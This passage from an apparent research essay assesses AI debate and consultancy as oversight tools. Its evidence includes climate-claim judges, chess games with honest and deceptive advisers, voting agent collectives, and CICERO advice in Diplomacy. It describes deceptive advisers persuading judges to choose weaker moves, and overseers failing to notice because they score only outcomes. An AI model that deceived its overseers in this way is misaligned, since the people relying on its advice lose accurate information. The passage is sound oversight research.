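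The researchers also ran AI judges on 146 true and 37 false climate claims. A judge who believed every claim would be right 80% of the time, so raw accuracy means little on that set. The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for climate claims and puts the advantage of debate over consultancy at 4% to 10% across the two subjects. Since the advantage shrinks between two neighbouring scientific topics, a relationship fitted on settled science may not hold for questions such as next year's budget.

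In the COVID-19 study, the debater with the true answer had better material, because the researchers found plenty of reliable sources for the true side of a claim and often had to search specifically for unreliable ones to support the false side. This advantage will probably be missing from open policy questions, where both sides may have good sources and the weaker side may have more of them. The experiment also did not involve weighing values, because each claim was either true or false.

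### The option nobody took

Strategic questions add another difficulty because the decision-maker sees the result of only one option. If a laboratory releases a model and nothing goes wrong, the release may still have been a mistake, since a release with a 10% chance of a serious accident will look fine afterwards nine times out of ten. If the laboratory waits instead, nobody learns whether the release would have gone badly.

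Chess shows how much noise this adds when the quality of a decision is known. Chess programs such as Stockfish score a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) looked at games in which one player was ahead by at least 100 centipawns after 20 moves each. That player went on to win about 71% of games between people and about 59% of games between AI systems.

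Suppose that good strategic decisions succeed 71% of the time and bad ones 29%. One judge picks the good option in 90% of cases and another in 60%. An overseer who can score only the results will see the first judge succeed 67% of the time and the second 54%, so the real gap of 30 points shrinks to 13. About 30 decisions from each judge would usually be enough to show that the first is better if the overseer had an answer key, but it would take about 230 from each using results alone. Few organisations make that many comparable decisions about anything important, let alone under two different judges.

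A chess engine removes this problem by scoring every legal move, including those nobody played. An experimenter can give a weak player two advisers who recommend different moves, one of them deceptively, and check the player's choice immediately. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes a version in which all the players are AI systems. Before each game, the experimenter randomly gives one player either a friendly adviser or one that tries to make it lose. The player is told the odds but not which adviser it has. This setup resembles consultancy more than debate, because nobody contradicts the adviser.

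### Chess players who heard opposing advisers

In *AI debate*, an online exercise, the organiser wrote the arguments of two pretend AI advisers for each of two chess positions and invited readers to choose a move. In the position with a fixed debate, all three readers who explained their choice picked the weaker move. One was rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation, well above the level the organiser had in mind.

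A 3–0 verdict was therefore wrong. This is a single position, and the organiser admitted that the two moves were close in strength, so it is weak evidence of how often readers would agree on a mistake. The readers' explanations are more informative. One reader trusted the honest adviser at first, but then noticed that it had overlooked a strong reply, couldn't follow the long line of moves it gave instead, and switched sides. The honest adviser lost because it was imperfect and hard to follow, and every reader saw the same flawed transcript.

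In the other position, a reader could question both advisers. The honest one recommended a quiet pawn move that left White the equivalent of two pawns ahead. The deceptive one recommended a more aggressive move that left White two pawns behind. The reader asked detailed questions, chose the aggressive move and reported 75% confidence. Afterwards, the reader checked with an engine and found that they had never asked the honest adviser about the decisive reply. Many people hope that in a debate, a judge who can ask questions will find the flaw. This case weakens that hope, because the judge also has to know where to look.

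Volunteers have played two whole chess games with one honest and two deceptive advisers. In one, the weaker player beat a computer opponent but at the end thought it 70% likely that one of the deceptive advisers was the honest one. The honest adviser had pushed for a poor queen move, and a deceptive adviser had talked the player out of it. In the other game, a beginner said afterwards that he had been sure one adviser was lying, but he followed that adviser's suggestion when time was short, took a rook and lost his queen on the next move. An overseer who judged these players by their results would have been wrong about how well each could tell who was honest. Two games are only anecdotal evidence, and confusion about chess notation affected the second.

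*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) reports on groups of AI agents that discuss and vote on chess moves, which are then scored by an engine. In two versions of the experiment, the groups played 17 moves from the worst category. For 16 of these, most of the honest agents had already backed the move in an earlier phase, and for ten of the 16 they were unanimous. Agreement therefore didn't rule out a blunder, but these counts cover only the bad moves, so they don't show how reliable unanimity was in general.

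The same study shows why counting right and wrong verdicts can be a poor measure for strategy. In one comparison, groups with an added overseer lost an average of 17 centipawns more per move than groups without one. A rank-based test across all turns found no real difference between the groups, but the ten worst moves, nine in one set of games and one in the other, accounted for 71% of the gap. Two judges may make the same number of mistakes while only one makes the mistakes that lose the game, and a label-free metric that predicts the number of errors would not distinguish between them.

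### How far chess resembles strategy

Chess shares some of the features that make strategic advice hard to judge. The advisers can see further ahead than the player, the consequences come many moves later, and both advisers can appeal to general principles that sound right. The player can't work through every line and has to decide whom to believe.

Chess lacks some of the difficulties of moral, policy and strategic questions. Everyone agrees on what winning means, both sides see the whole board, and the rules determine every option. Players also learn the result of every game they play, so their intuition about a position may be better than an executive's intuition about a release. An experimenter can run all four metrics on chess debates and compare them with the engine's answer, and could add the mirrored boards that Fluri and colleagues used. But a good result would mostly be evidence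 about the judge's ability to follow an argument about consequences when the goal is fixed.

Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private and may break them, is closer to real strategy than chess is. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), an AI system called CICERO suggested moves and messages to players in a dozen games. The advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes beat them, and just reading it could help players who didn't follow it. The study didn't set advisers against each other, however. Whether advice was good also depended on what the other players secretly intended, so an experimenter would have far fewer known answers to check it against than in chess.

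An experimenter can add unclear goals to chess and still have an answer key. The experimenter could tell the judge that one adviser is aiming for a win and the other for a safe draw, and leave the judge to decide which matters more in that tournament. The engine can still identify the best move for each goal, so the experimenter can check whether the judge understood the consequences. But the engine can't determine whether the player should have wanted the draw. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model faces the same kind of question, because it has to choose how much delay to accept for how much safety, and people there may disagree.
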